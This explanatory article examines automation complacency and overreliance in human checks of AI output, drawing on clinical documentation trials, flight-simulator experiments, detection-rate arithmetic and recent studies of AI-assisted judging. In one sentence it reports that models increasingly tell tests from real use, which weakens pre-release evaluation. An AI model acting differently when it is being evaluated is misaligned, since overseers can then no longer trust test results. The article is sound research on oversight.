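# Automation complacency and overreliance in the quality control of AI output

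## What a quality check assumes, and how people over-rely on machines

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after the system has worked well for a long time. Researchers first measured it in flight simulators. It has since become a concern wherever people check AI-written text or code before anyone uses it.

Discharge summaries in a children's emergency department are a typical case. A language model drafts the summary from the child's chart, and a doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of this process at a single hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either the usual templates or an AI draft, and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The doctors changed something in 48 of those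 58. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the chart, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly. Their signatures therefore covered a fairly thorough check for the first kind of error and a poor check for the second. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the final medical records as seriously consequential, and counts of 22 are small, so the trial is better evidence about what doctors notice than about harm to patients.

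### Terms for a missed error

Suppose a patient's chart has "97% RA", a nurse's shorthand for an oxygen saturation of 97 per cent on room air, and the software's draft has "97 per cent, measured on the right arm". A doctor who has signed two hundred good drafts in a row, and signs this one without opening the chart, is complacent. Another doctor opens the chart and sees that the nurse uses RA for room air everywhere else, but keeps the draft's wording because the software is usually right. This doctor shows automation bias, which means giving an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. Both doctors sign the same false sentence, but more time with the chart would help only the first, because the second has already seen the evidence.

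*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias appeared in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This evidence comes from alarms and decision aids and is much older than AI-drafted prose, so it gives reason to expect trouble with AI drafts but does not show how much.

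Psychologists also sort the resulting mistakes by what the machine did. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a penicillin allergy because the hospital's software gave no warning, and a commission error by prescribing a wrong dose from the draft. A generated summary can lead to both, because readers may accept what it gets wrong and miss what it leaves out.

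All of these terms except the last pair describe somebody's state of mind, and an auditor who finds a wrong sentence above a signature usually cannot tell what the signer was thinking. Alberdi (2009) argued that complacency often looks like the natural explanation when the real cause is a complicated decision under uncertainty, one that depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool. The doctor may not have known the nurse's shorthand. It is therefore useful to define overreliance by the outcome alone, as accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the psychological cause. (The older literature uses the word a little differently. Parasuraman and Riley defined the "misuse" of automation as overreliance, and counted failures of monitoring among its results.) Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who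 distrusts the software and rewrites correct sentences into incorrect ones is therefore not relying on it appropriately either.

### Six assumptions behind a final check

The discharge draft came from a generative model, an AI model that produces new text, images, audio or code. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of such systems as "jagged", because they succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A checker therefore cannot infer from a hard passage done well that the easy ones are right. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. TechTarget reported on one called MedAgentBrief, which each night drafted a summary of a patient's hospital stay, revised it against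 the notes in date order, cross-checked it and added citations. The physician saw the summary only after these steps, when the system emailed it. MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 summaries over ten weeks.

Most organisations check AI output the way they check everything else. They specify the product, make it, check it and sign it off, without systematic checks after release. This fixed sequence is called linear quality control. The alternative, continuous assurance, keeps checking after release and tightens or relaxes the checks according to measured errors. AI output can violate each of the six assumptions that make linear quality control sound: the specification is fixed, the process is stable, defects are recognisable, the checker keeps pace, successive checks fail independently, and the product does not change after release.

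A request to a model rarely settles what a good answer would be, so the checker has to supply the standard while reading. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* draws on interviews about notes that software drafts from a recorded consultation. Clinicians cut text that one of them called "too wordy and paragraphy", replaced colloquial wording with medical terms, or preferred plainer language for the summary that a patient would read. Two careful clinicians could turn the same draft into different notes, and a count of their edits would mix corrections of fact with matters of style.

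An AI system is also less stable than a machine tool, because the same request can produce a different answer the next time and the supplier can replace the model without any visible change to the user. *ChatGPT in precision medicine*, a review, cites a study of ear, nose and throat medicine in which 25% of repeated queries got inconsistent answers. That figure comes from an earlier generation of models and is little guide to the rate today. Whatever the current rate, a run of good drafts last month is weaker evidence about this morning's draft than a run of good bolts would be about the next bolt.

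A defect in generated text is hard to recognise because it is as polished as the correct text around it. The discharge trial suggests that wrongly expanded abbreviations are especially hard to catch, since doctors let 16 of 22 through. These errors sound medical and correspond to something in the chart, whereas an unsupported addition has nothing there to match it.

A model writes in seconds what takes minutes to verify, so the checker may not keep pace. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised trial that 17 eye doctors completed at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who reviewed and edited AI drafts finished a discharge summary 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds sooner to 32 seconds later, so the difference may be due to chance. On referral letters the reviewers took longer. People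 under pressure can achieve the promised time saving by reading less. CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation, summarised an Ada Lovelace Institute study of AI transcription tools in social work, where a worker must sign off the output before it goes any further. Some staff spent an hour checking carefully, while others skimmed the text in minutes and pasted it into the case system. Recorded errors included invented suicidal thoughts. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, though their perceptions of the tools' accuracy and of the "human in the loop" vary significantly.

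Successive checks may miss the same errors because whatever makes a passage convincing to one reader makes it convincing to the next. The same is true of machines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer substantially more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. An AI judge, meaning an AI model that grades or checks another model's output, may therefore be weakest on the errors it is needed to catch. Using a judge of a different design may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model with a different design. Successive human checks can do better. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system,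 doctors in training edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries, and the senior physicians who read the notes after them flagged more inaccuracies in those that had begun as AI drafts. The senior physicians therefore caught some errors that the trainees had missed, though the count excludes errors that both groups missed.

Finally, an AI tool can change after release when its supplier updates it, or its users can bring it new kinds of work, and a test before release covers neither. Bengio and colleagues add that such tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Voluntary feedback from users is a poor substitute for checking. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, followed an AI assistant at a European university hospital from a one-month pilot with 28 physicians to general use by 1,028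 people, who held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. The volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot, and Yuksel concluded that routine use discourages reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

### The arithmetic of a check

Let q be the error rate, the share of drafts that contain a defect, and let s be the detection rate, the share of the defects present that the check finds. A defect that passes every check and reaches the user is an escaped defect. If each faulty draft has one defect, and the checker repairs whatever the check finds, then the share of drafts that go out with a defect is

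escaped defects = q(1 − s).

If 5% of 1,000 drafts are faulty (q = 5%) and a checker finds 80% of the faulty ones (s = 80%), the checker catches 40 of the 50 faulty drafts and misses 10, or 1% of the total. If a second checker also finds 80% of defects and the two fail independently, the second catches 8 of the remaining 10, leaving 2 faulty drafts in 1,000, or 0.2%.

Suppose instead that the newcomer misses 60% of what the first checker missed. Then 6 drafts escape, or 0.6%, three times as many. Testing the newcomer alone might not reveal the problem, because the newcomer could still find 40 of the 50 faulty drafts and miss 10. The first checker would have missed six of those 10 and caught the other four. Errors that two checkers tend to miss together are called shared errors. They are why adding more AI judges, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) puts it, "helps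 less than their number suggests".

Two checkers can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some defects are harder to see. In the discharge trial the doctors missed 4 of 22 unsupported additions and 16 of 22 wrong abbreviations, or 45% of the 44 errors together. Suppose a second doctor with the same miss rates read each draft without seeing the first doctor's corrections. Multiplying the rates separately for each kind of error, about 3% of the additions and 53% of the abbreviations would survive both readings. That averages to 28% of all the errors, nearly all of them abbreviations. Multiplying the overall rate, 45% by 45%, gives only about 21% because it ignores the difference between the two kinds. A third doctor would hardly help with the abbreviations, but a list of the hospital's shorthand might.

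The detection rate also depends on how long the checker looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from company filings that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. A stopwatch favours the analyst who left both errors in. To connect minutes with errors, Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of search that Koopman set out in 1946:

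s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k),

where V is the number of minutes spent checking and k is the mean time it takes to find a defect that is there. The formula follows from assuming that a steady search has the same chance of success in every further minute, however long it has already gone on. With k = 5 minutes, a two-minute skim finds 33% of defects, five minutes find 63%, eight find 80% and sixteen find 96%. At an error rate of 5%, the first eight minutes bring escaped defects down from 5% to 1%, and the next eight bring them down only from 1% to 0.2%. (How long it pays to go on is a separate calculation, which needs the cost of an escaped defect.)

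The 0.2% matches the figure for two independent checks above because, under the search law, an independent second check of eight minutes is worth exactly as much as eight more minutes from the first checker. But the law assumes that anyone who looks long enough finds every defect, so it overestimates the benefit of both when the checkers would not recognise the defect. A doctor who reads "right arm" and believes it will not find the error by rereading. For defects of this sort, the share found levels off well below 100%, however long the checker looks.

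### Scoring right and wrong cases separately

Estimating s takes some care, because the obvious measure of a checker, the share of all decisions that were correct, can hide overreliance almost completely. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, a clerk who approves every draft unread is correct 950 times and scores 95%. A conscientious checker who rejects 40 of the 50 faulty drafts, but also mistakenly rejects 60 of the 950 sound ones, is correct 930 times and scores 93%, which is lower than the clerk's score. The clerk's score also rises as the model improves, reaching 99% when q falls to 1%.

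The remedy is to score the checker separately on items the AI got right and items it got wrong. This shows that the clerk accepts 100% of the sound drafts but rejects none of the faulty ones, while the conscientious checker accepts 94% of the sound drafts and rejects 80% of the faulty ones. That example is invented, but the same effect appeared in Skitka's flight simulation. People with an automated aid gave more correct responses overall than people without one (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100), but missed far more of the six events that the aid failed to announce (2.44 against 0.18).

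Experimenters often refine this by having people answer alone before they see the AI's advice and then answer again. When this is done to reduce overreliance, it is called cognitive forcing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios to analyse the answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance, even if overall accuracy is high. Neither ratio covers cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong at the start, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, found only limited research on whether they are valid across different fields. Checkers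 at work seldom record a first answer, so an organisation can usually get only the simpler pair of measures for quality control, sound items accepted and faulty items rejected.

Measuring how well checkers catch errors requires knowing which items were faulty. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records, since a count of edits doesn't measure the errors that doctors missed. Someone must then audit a sample against the chart, or plant known errors in the work and count how many the checkers find. Some tools make even comparing drafts with final versions impossible. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body-camera audio, and the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the text. EFF, an American digital-rights group, examined the product and concluded that neither police chiefs nor outside researchers have any meaningful way to audit its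 use.

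## Flight-simulator experiments that first measured complacency

People in aviation argued about complacency long before anyone measured it. Wiener asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term was useful for air safety, according to *Complacency*, an article from the aviation-safety company Aerossurance. Simulators made measurement possible because the experimenter decides which failures occur and therefore knows which ones a person missed.

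### Watching gauges that a computer already watches

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people worked at a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Each participant steered and managed the fuel by hand while watching engine gauges that software was also monitoring. The software missed some malfunctions, and the participant had to notice them.

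The researchers defined the software's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed at either a low or a high level throughout. For the others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose software had alternating reliability.

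When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. The poor results in the main task therefore cannot have come from gauges that were hard to read or from people who did not understand them. Those results appeared only when participants also had to attend to steering and fuel. For the same reason, an organisation that tests its checkers when they have no other work to do is likely to overestimate their detection rate on the job.

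### An aid that gives instructions

The software of 1993 could fail only by missing something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied an aid that also told people what to do, so it could give them wrong instructions. In their simulation, people with the aid scored better overall than people without it but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. Skitka's report to NASA describes how the simulation worked.

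Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons whenever one or more gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six.

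People followed the wrong directives more often than not, on average 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nine of 39 participants followed all six, and only one followed none. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this very well. Participants put its accuracy at about 82%, when it was really 94%. Errors of both kinds were more common among people who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The students answered these questions after the flights, however, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. (Whether people who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors is unclear, because the table of correlations in the report points one way and the commentary on it points the other.)

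The published averages also give a rough estimate of how much the aid helped. On the 88 events it handled correctly, people with the aid made 11.2 more correct responses than people without it. Over all 100 events they made only 5.0 more, so they must have made about 6.2 fewer on the other twelve. Per event, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 52 points when it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the net benefit would disappear once the aid was wrong on about 20% of events instead of 12%. It would disappear even at 12% if a mistake on those events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on the rest. Whether imperfect automation improves a process therefore depends on how much harm its failures do as well as how often they happen.

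Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays in simulated flights where both omission and commission errors were possible. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they reanalyzed the data, and careful people may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots were also likely to remember expected cues that had not been there, so a checker's sincere account of what they looked at is weak evidence that they looked at it.

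### Complacency and bias as effects of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both missing a gauge and obeying a wrong instruction partly to attention. Researchers had previously treated automation bias, which includes the second error, as a special case of the biases that affect decisions in general. The review found automation bias in both teams and individuals.

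The simulators show how this could work. A person who is steering can look properly at only one part of the screen at a time. Steering errors appear as soon as attention lapses, while a look at the automated gauges usually reveals no problem. The person's attention drifts towards the steering, so they don't see a failure that the software misses. When an aid does display a message, it attracts the person's attention and supplies an answer, so they may never look at the gauge that contradicts it.

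Complacency disappeared in the 1993 study when the gauges were the only task, which is good evidence for this account. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) also supports it, since its 96 participants detected fewer failures under a high workload than under a low one. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a simulation based on networks that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of changing reliability and task complexity. Such a network has no attitudes, so learning from experience can in principle produce the pattern without smugness or laziness, but this does not establish that people learn in the same way.

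The account explains commission errors less well. Skitka points out that people may fail to look for the other information, or they may notice it and discount it, like the doctor who opens the chart and still keeps the draft's wording. Only the first is a failure to look, and a record of button presses cannot show which one occurred.

### Is it complacent to ignore a reliable machine?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. A person cannot watch several instruments at once, and checking a gauge means looking away from the flight path. The more reliable the automation, the less often a check finds anything, so a sensible person checks less often. Because failures can come and go between checks, even someone who checks at the optimal rate will miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out that rate and show that the person checked less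 often. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, sets out this requirement and adds that the optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously.

Skitka's simulation gives an idea of how much the objection matters. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and then reset itself, so a person had to look at the gauges about every ten seconds, or 400 times in the 4,000-second experiment, to be sure of seeing every event. Without the aid, those 400 looks would find 78 events, or about one for every five looks. With the aid, a person needed unprompted looks only to find the four events it failed to announce, or one for every hundred looks. People with the aid therefore had good reason to look less often, and missing more events does not prove that they looked too little.

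Other results from the same experiment make the participants' behaviour harder to defend as rational. People with the aid did not steer significantly better, as they should have if they had been saving their glances for the steering. Checking a directive also took much less effort than searching for an unannounced event, because people knew from the directive where to look. Six of the aid's 94 directives were wrong, so about one check in 16 would have exposed an error, or one in five or six by the participants' own estimate of the aid's accuracy. They still followed about two thirds of the wrong directives. One could argue that this was rational because the students were taking part for course credit and a wrong button press had no consequences for them, but that argument would hardly apply to an airline pilot.

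Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and calculates the best one, which in this model is the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. If a long run of success had made them complacent, their monitoring should have become worse, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not account for the poor performance. Evidence that people monitor reliable automation badly therefore does not establish that they do so because they have come to trust it.

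Eye tracking records how often people look at a display, which otherwise has to be inferred from what they miss. The 2019 experiment tracked participants' eyes while they supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They spread their attention about equally over all the displays for the whole session, and detected failures about equally well on each. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people neglect the most reliable machine most. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* concludes that people by default trust a set of automated displays as a whole.

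Yet researchers cannot tell from eye tracking whether people looked often enough. The least reliable display was wrong six times as often as the most reliable one, so by a simple standard people should look at it more often. If Bagheri and Jamieson's result carried over to several displays, however, equal attention could be right. Looking also does not guarantee detection. As SKYbrary points out, whether someone detects a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence they want before they act, neither of which depends on how often they look.

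This dispute is largely about who has to change. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The same article describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when a team of track workers walked back after lunch without having trains stopped. They had walked the same way earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again, and all of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. The word describes their state of mind fairly well but gives a manager little to act on, whereas the railway could change whatever allowed the team to walk back with trains still running.

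Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to any definition of complacency as too little checking. An organisation that calls a checker complacent has to say how much checking would have been enough. The 1993 result still holds as a finding about detection, because participants missed the failures whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the problem. In another experiment in the same simulator, Skitka divided 144 students into 48 who flew alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify every directive, but was first taught about omission and commission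 errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

Most of these measures had no measurable effect. The prompt made no difference, and ordering people to verify worked no better than reminding them that they could. Pairs did no better than individuals, which is evidence against expecting a second person to halve the misses. Only explaining the errors helped, reducing the wrong directives that people followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It did not change omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version. This is probably because a wrong directive appears at a definite moment, when a person can remember the explanation, while an unannounced event gives no such cue. The result also qualifies the 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training reduced the wrong directives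 followed by about a third, which is worthwhile, but the trained group still followed more than two out of six.

Another approach is adaptive automation, in which tasks pass back and forth between person and machine. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. It was meant to keep the benefits of automation while preserving pilots' awareness of the system and their ability to take over by hand. Returning the automated task to the operator at intervals seems to restore some watchfulness. The 2000 paper on the connectionist model lists this effect among the established findings that the model reproduces, and Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, cite a 1996 paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in support of it.

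Bailey and colleagues' own experiments were less encouraging. In the first, 40 students steered, managed resources and watched for failures in an automated system. For half of them, a computer switched the steering between manual and automatic based on an index of mental engagement, which was measured through scalp electrodes and updated every two seconds. Each of the others had the steering switched at the same times as a partner in the first half, regardless of their own brain activity. Matching the switches to the person's engagement had no significant effect on any measure of performance. People more prone to complacency did, though, have a better understanding of what was happening in the simulation.

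In the second experiment, participants could switch on the automatic steering for ten seconds at a time. They managed their resources worse than people who had no control over the switching, and found the work more demanding. Deciding when to use the automation had become an additional task. Both experiments switched control of the steering but kept the monitored system automated throughout, so they provide little evidence about the more direct remedy of having people temporarily do the task they normally only supervise. For AI drafts, that would mean having the checker write some of the documents from scratch.

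Training can also expose people to automation failures instead of only describing them. The simulator results suggest that the timing of those failures matters. In 1993, software whose reliability changed kept people watching, while software that missed many malfunctions throughout did not. In 2019, a display that was wrong 30% of the time got no more attention than one that was wrong 5% of the time. One possible reason is that people can get as used to frequent failure as they do to success. If so, a useful training session would let the automation work well for long enough to win people's confidence, then have it fail more than once without warning. These experiments did not test whether the resulting watchfulness would last through weeks of work with a system that rarely fails.

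## Experiments in which people check an AI's answers

People in the simulators missed failures mainly when flying took up their attention. Someone who checks an AI's answer often has just one item on the screen and the means to test it, so divided attention explains less of what they miss. Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 examined other influences: the effort of correcting an answer, the belief that an AI produced it, the explanation that comes with it, and help from an AI that has its own answer to the question.

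### The effort of making a correction

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. The figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their figures were wrong.

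Some participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. They marked fewer figures as incorrect than the others did. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. (The difference in accuracy vanished when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.)

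The abstract emphasizes the missed errors, which is fair if the check is meant to catch them. As with the clerk who approves every draft unread, the accuracy score alone would make the typing requirement look like an improvement. The improvement would look larger in ordinary work, where most figures are right.

People who check AI drafts usually also have to correct the errors they find. A doctor who finds a wrong sentence has to rewrite it, while accepting it takes no work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each item is right and another correct the items that the first group flags, but they did not test this.

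The researchers offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but this made no difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been trying and found some of the errors too difficult. They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the definition rules printed at the bottom of every screen, although guessing would have caught half. Since the same people caught about four fifths of the other errors, they were not simply accepting everything, and most of them must have thought that the figures that broke a rule were correct. The experiment used few tables, so one awkward table could account for much of the gap, but a bonus is unlikely to help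 a checker who misunderstands the rule.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. The test also gave them an advantage, because a tendency to reject figures helps when four out of seven are wrong but may not when few are.

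People who met three wrong figures at the start did not check the rest more carefully. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of early errors. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. These participants saw a summary of the tool's failures and could decide not to use it, whereas the people checking emissions figures had to notice the early errors themselves and check every figure regardless. Seeing a tool fail may therefore make people less willing to use it without making them better at checking it.

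### The same mistake from a colleague and from an AI

The emissions experiment attributed every figure to an AI, so it could not show whether people would treat a person's mistakes differently. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, already graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct, and then gave their own grade. In half the cases four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was three points too harsh. In the other half only one was correct and the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was three points too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

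When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. The difference of 0.20 points is 14% of the 1.39-point gap. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of that gap.

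When the 5 was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points for a colleague's grade and 1.8 for an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. By that measure, teachers left nearly half of the harsh error uncorrected when the grade was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label added only 7 to 10 percentage points. They left almost two thirds of the lenient error uncorrected when that grade was attributed to a colleague. These shares are approximate because the averages include teachers who overshot the fair grade. Most of the uncorrected error therefore had little to do with AI. Teachers seem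 to stay close to a grade they have already seen, whoever gave it. If so, asking them for their own grade before showing them the proposed one, a form of cognitive forcing, would help much more than hiding the AI label.

The list of correct answers makes this a good test of automation bias, because every teacher had the information needed to correct the grade. It also makes the task easier than real marking. Each teacher graded only one exercise, and no student's record depended on the result.

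The reason the label matters only for harsh grades is less clear. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered questions about the grader's competence only after giving their own grades. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, while the researchers' analysis attributes the effect to a higher opinion of the AI's ability.

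Monash Business School also reports that younger, better qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap. This evidence does not justify choosing checkers by age.

### Showing where the AI saw a defect

The teachers knew nothing about how the AI had reached its grade. An explanation might help a checker tell a good answer from a bad one. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this at a Siemens electronics factory in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The workers on one shift each inspected 200 photographs of products for missing, wrong or faulty components. They had 35 minutes, a photograph of a faultless product for comparison, and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless).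 Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the AI located the likely defect. At 200 per worker, the 9,600 assessments correspond to 48 workers.

Workers with the heat map found 93% of the defective products, compared with 82% for workers with only the score. They took no longer, at about five seconds per photograph. They overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the other group, and followed 98.6% of its correct ones, compared with 93.5%.

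Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defective products and the accuracy on faultless ones. The AI alone reached 95.6%, workers with the heat map 96.3%, and workers with only the score 88.6%. Adding a worker who saw only the score therefore made the process less accurate than using the AI alone, partly because these workers overruled so many correct predictions.

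In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each judged whether a lung lesion was visible in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was again higher with heat maps (83.8% against 79.1%), but for a different reason. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the AI's right predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The heat maps made these radiologists more inclined to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right.

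The heat map may have worked in the factory because it led workers to evidence they could check for themselves. They could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless product and see whether a component was missing. Radiologists had no such reference and still had to decide whether a highlighted shadow was a lesion.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on explanations and concludes that confidence figures, highlighted features and written reasons often fail to improve how people rely on AI, and can increase overreliance, especially when the model is confidently wrong. In a fact-checking experiment cited in the review (Jain and colleagues, 2026), people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. The factory result is therefore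 good evidence that heat maps help in that kind of inspection, but not that explanations in general make people better checkers.

### Help that leads people to repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own, in which 416 people recruited through Prolific answered 3,957 questions. Many of these come up when people oversee AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each question without help. Three others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale. Another three worked through the question in steps with Gemini 3 Flash, which filled in the steps it was confident about and left the rest to the person. That makes nine judgements on each question, or 35,613 in all. (Newer models have since overtaken both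 of these.)

The researchers scored each group of three as a committee, taking the answer that most of its members gave. They compared this with an answer the same model had given separately. Committees without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, close to Sonnet's 65.3%. Help barely changed their total score, but it changed which questions they got right.

| Help given to the committee | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
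|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Steps filled in by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Out of 1,000 such questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Committees would answer 127 of those correctly without help, but only 71 with Sonnet's suggestions. On the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, the suggestions would raise the committees' correct answers from 498 to 546. The total would fall by only 8, but the gains are all on questions where Sonnet needed no correction. An organisation that employs people to catch the AI's errors would lose 56 of the 127 catches, or 44%.

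Committees shared more of Sonnet's errors when they saw its suggestions. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions when the committees worked without help, and on 28% when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%. The errors of unaided committees were also less correlated with either model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). Unaided people were therefore useful as a second check even though they were no more accurate than the models, but much of that usefulness disappeared when they saw a model's suggestions first.

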